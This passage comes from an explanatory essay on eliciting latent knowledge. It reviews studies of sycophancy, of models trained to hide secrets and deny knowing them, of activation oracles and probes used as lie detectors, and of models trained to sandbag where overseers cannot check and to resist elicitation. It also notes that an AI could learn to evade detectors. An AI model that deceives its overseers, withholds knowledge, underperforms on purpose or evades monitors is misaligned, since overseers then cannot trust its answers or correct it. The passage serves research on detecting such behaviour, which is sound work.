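The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model judged whether one-digit sums were right and was given a label for how far the evaluator could be swayed. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point and accepting it earned *s* points, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. The researchers then tested the model with the label for *s* = 0, which represents an evaluator who gives no points for false agreement. On average it accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, against 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to reduce the sycophancy.

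Whenever *s* was below 1, honesty earned more reward than agreement, so training included evaluators who rewarded honest answers. The model had to extend that pattern a little further. ELK needs a model to extend it to questions that would have fooled every evaluator in the training data, and nobody has tested that.

### Secrets that a model keeps

In other tests, the model denies knowing something that its behaviour shows it knows. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt and refuses to reveal it. The third answers as if the user is a woman, or in another version a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

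A smaller language model then acts as the auditor. The researchers tell it what sort of secret to look for, and it has to guess the secret from a conversation and the elicitation method's output. The baseline is its success with the conversation alone.

In the best methods, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it finish the sentence. The auditor then succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Methods that looked inside the model by reading its activations also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. Every method was largely ineffective on direct questions about the secret word. When asked directly for a secret, the model can refuse without retrieving it, so the activations may not contain it.

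Having a model finish a sentence seems to work by bypassing the secrecy it learned in a short round of fine-tuning. A human simulator hasn't learned to keep secrets, and would probably complete "The truth is" with whatever a person would believe, because it was only ever trained to report that.

### Reporters that read activations

An activation oracle, which closely resembles ARC's reporter, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and requests for the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. The training never used activations from a model with a secret.

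The oracles nevertheless recovered some of the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had trained into their models. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time and got the hidden instruction right 59% of the time, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On two of the three kinds of secret, they did at least as well as the method of finishing the model's sentence.

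In a harder test, the researchers taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the openly available models could name a detail such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% before any oracle training. When asked directly, the models answered over 80% of such questions. The oracles may have scored low partly because the facts were barely present in the activations for a name.

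Oracles also often guess when they have little evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express doubt. A vault owner therefore could not tell which answers were guesses.

An oracle may also take a shortcut by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text, as any reader could. This would make it a small-scale version of the human simulator in ARC's vault example. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this shortcut as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. The tests on secrets and fictional people guard against it because the answer is not in the text, but most of the oracle's training data does not.

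*Telling FIBS* (October 2026), a larger comparison, suggests that oracles still add little to what asking the model reveals. It tests detectors on eight models trained to pursue hidden goals and lie about them. The researchers removed each model's written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

| Method | Median ranking score | Lies caught when 2% of honest answers set off an alarm |
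|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.94 | 43% |
| Probe | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model's own answer | 0.91 | 39% |

The second column of figures matters more in practice. If a model gave 10,000 honest answers and told 100 lies, the oracle would wrongly flag 200 honest answers and miss 57 of the lies. On a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, four kinds of probe scored 0.60 to 0.64, not much better than guessing.

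### Making the models harder to read

Recovering a secret is weak evidence that a method works if the model reveals the secret as soon as someone asks in the right way. Experimenters have therefore tried to build models that keep secrets better, and they have had to correct some of their own results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported that reading activations worked very well for recovering a secret word. They later found that training on so few examples had left unusual patterns in the activations, which revealed the word. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of that success disappeared.

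The 13 models that Cooney built to test lie detection also leave out an important case, an AI that has learned to evade the detectors. All 13 reason openly about their hidden behaviour before denying it in their answer, and Cooney did not train any of them to evade detection. An AI under pressure to avoid detection might learn to do so.

The newest test comes closer to ARC's problem. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer correctly when they predict that the overseer knows the answer and to answer badly on purpose when they predict that the overseer doesn't, so the overseer's checks would find nothing wrong. They also trained the models to resist attempts to extract the answer, and checked that the models still knew more than the overseer, since a model that has lost the knowledge has nothing to elicit.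 Their strongest model resists elicitation much better than earlier ones.

This fills part of the gap that Mallen and colleagues described, because the model misleads people only where they cannot check. But the model still has to switch between two ways of answering, which a method might detect, whereas a human simulator answers the same way throughout.

Another approach uses models that experimenters did not train to keep secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes Chinese language models that withhold information on censored subjects. Their developers trained them for public use, so the concealment should not have the artifacts of a small laboratory fine-tune. As in tests with planted secrets, the researchers know the answers, which are ordinary facts that people can understand.

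### What can a good score prove?

That last limit applies to every test in this section. To score a method, somebody has to know the right answer, so the experimenters can only pretend that they can't check it. They are measuring easy-to-hard generalisation on questions that people can settle. Such a test cannot include a fact that no person could recognise, or a predictor that has no concept of a diamond. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which also leaves out ontology mismatch, lists models with hidden knowledge among useful directions for further work.

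A score is also an average, so even a high one cannot show that a method meets ARC's worst-case standard. A probe that recovers 75% of the gap fails that standard, and even one that recovered 100% would not have passed, because the next model might store its knowledge differently.

Experimenters mostly accept this but reply that the models in use are what matter. Burns and colleagues argued that a way to draw out GPT-4's full abilities with weak supervision would be useful immediately, whatever it implied about superhuman systems. Mallen and colleagues similarly argued that probes no more accurate than people can still help if they make different mistakes. If a reviewer and a probe each miss 10% of faulty programs, and their misses are independent, only 1% of those programs get past both.

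They can also say that later experiments catch the mistakes of earlier ones. A better control showed that the first result on the secret word was wrong, and varying the wording of the questions showed that CCS was less robust than it had looked.

These tests are good evidence against the view that the theorem or ARC's counterexamples settle what will happen with real models, but weaker evidence against ARC's worry that a method might suddenly fail beyond human level. The trends are mildly encouraging about this worry, since larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors and probes recovered more of the gap on more capable quirky models. But in neither case had the model learned to predict a supervisor as well as a future AI may predict people. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results with human supervisors who know much less than the model, such as eight-year-olds teaching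 the strongest models available.
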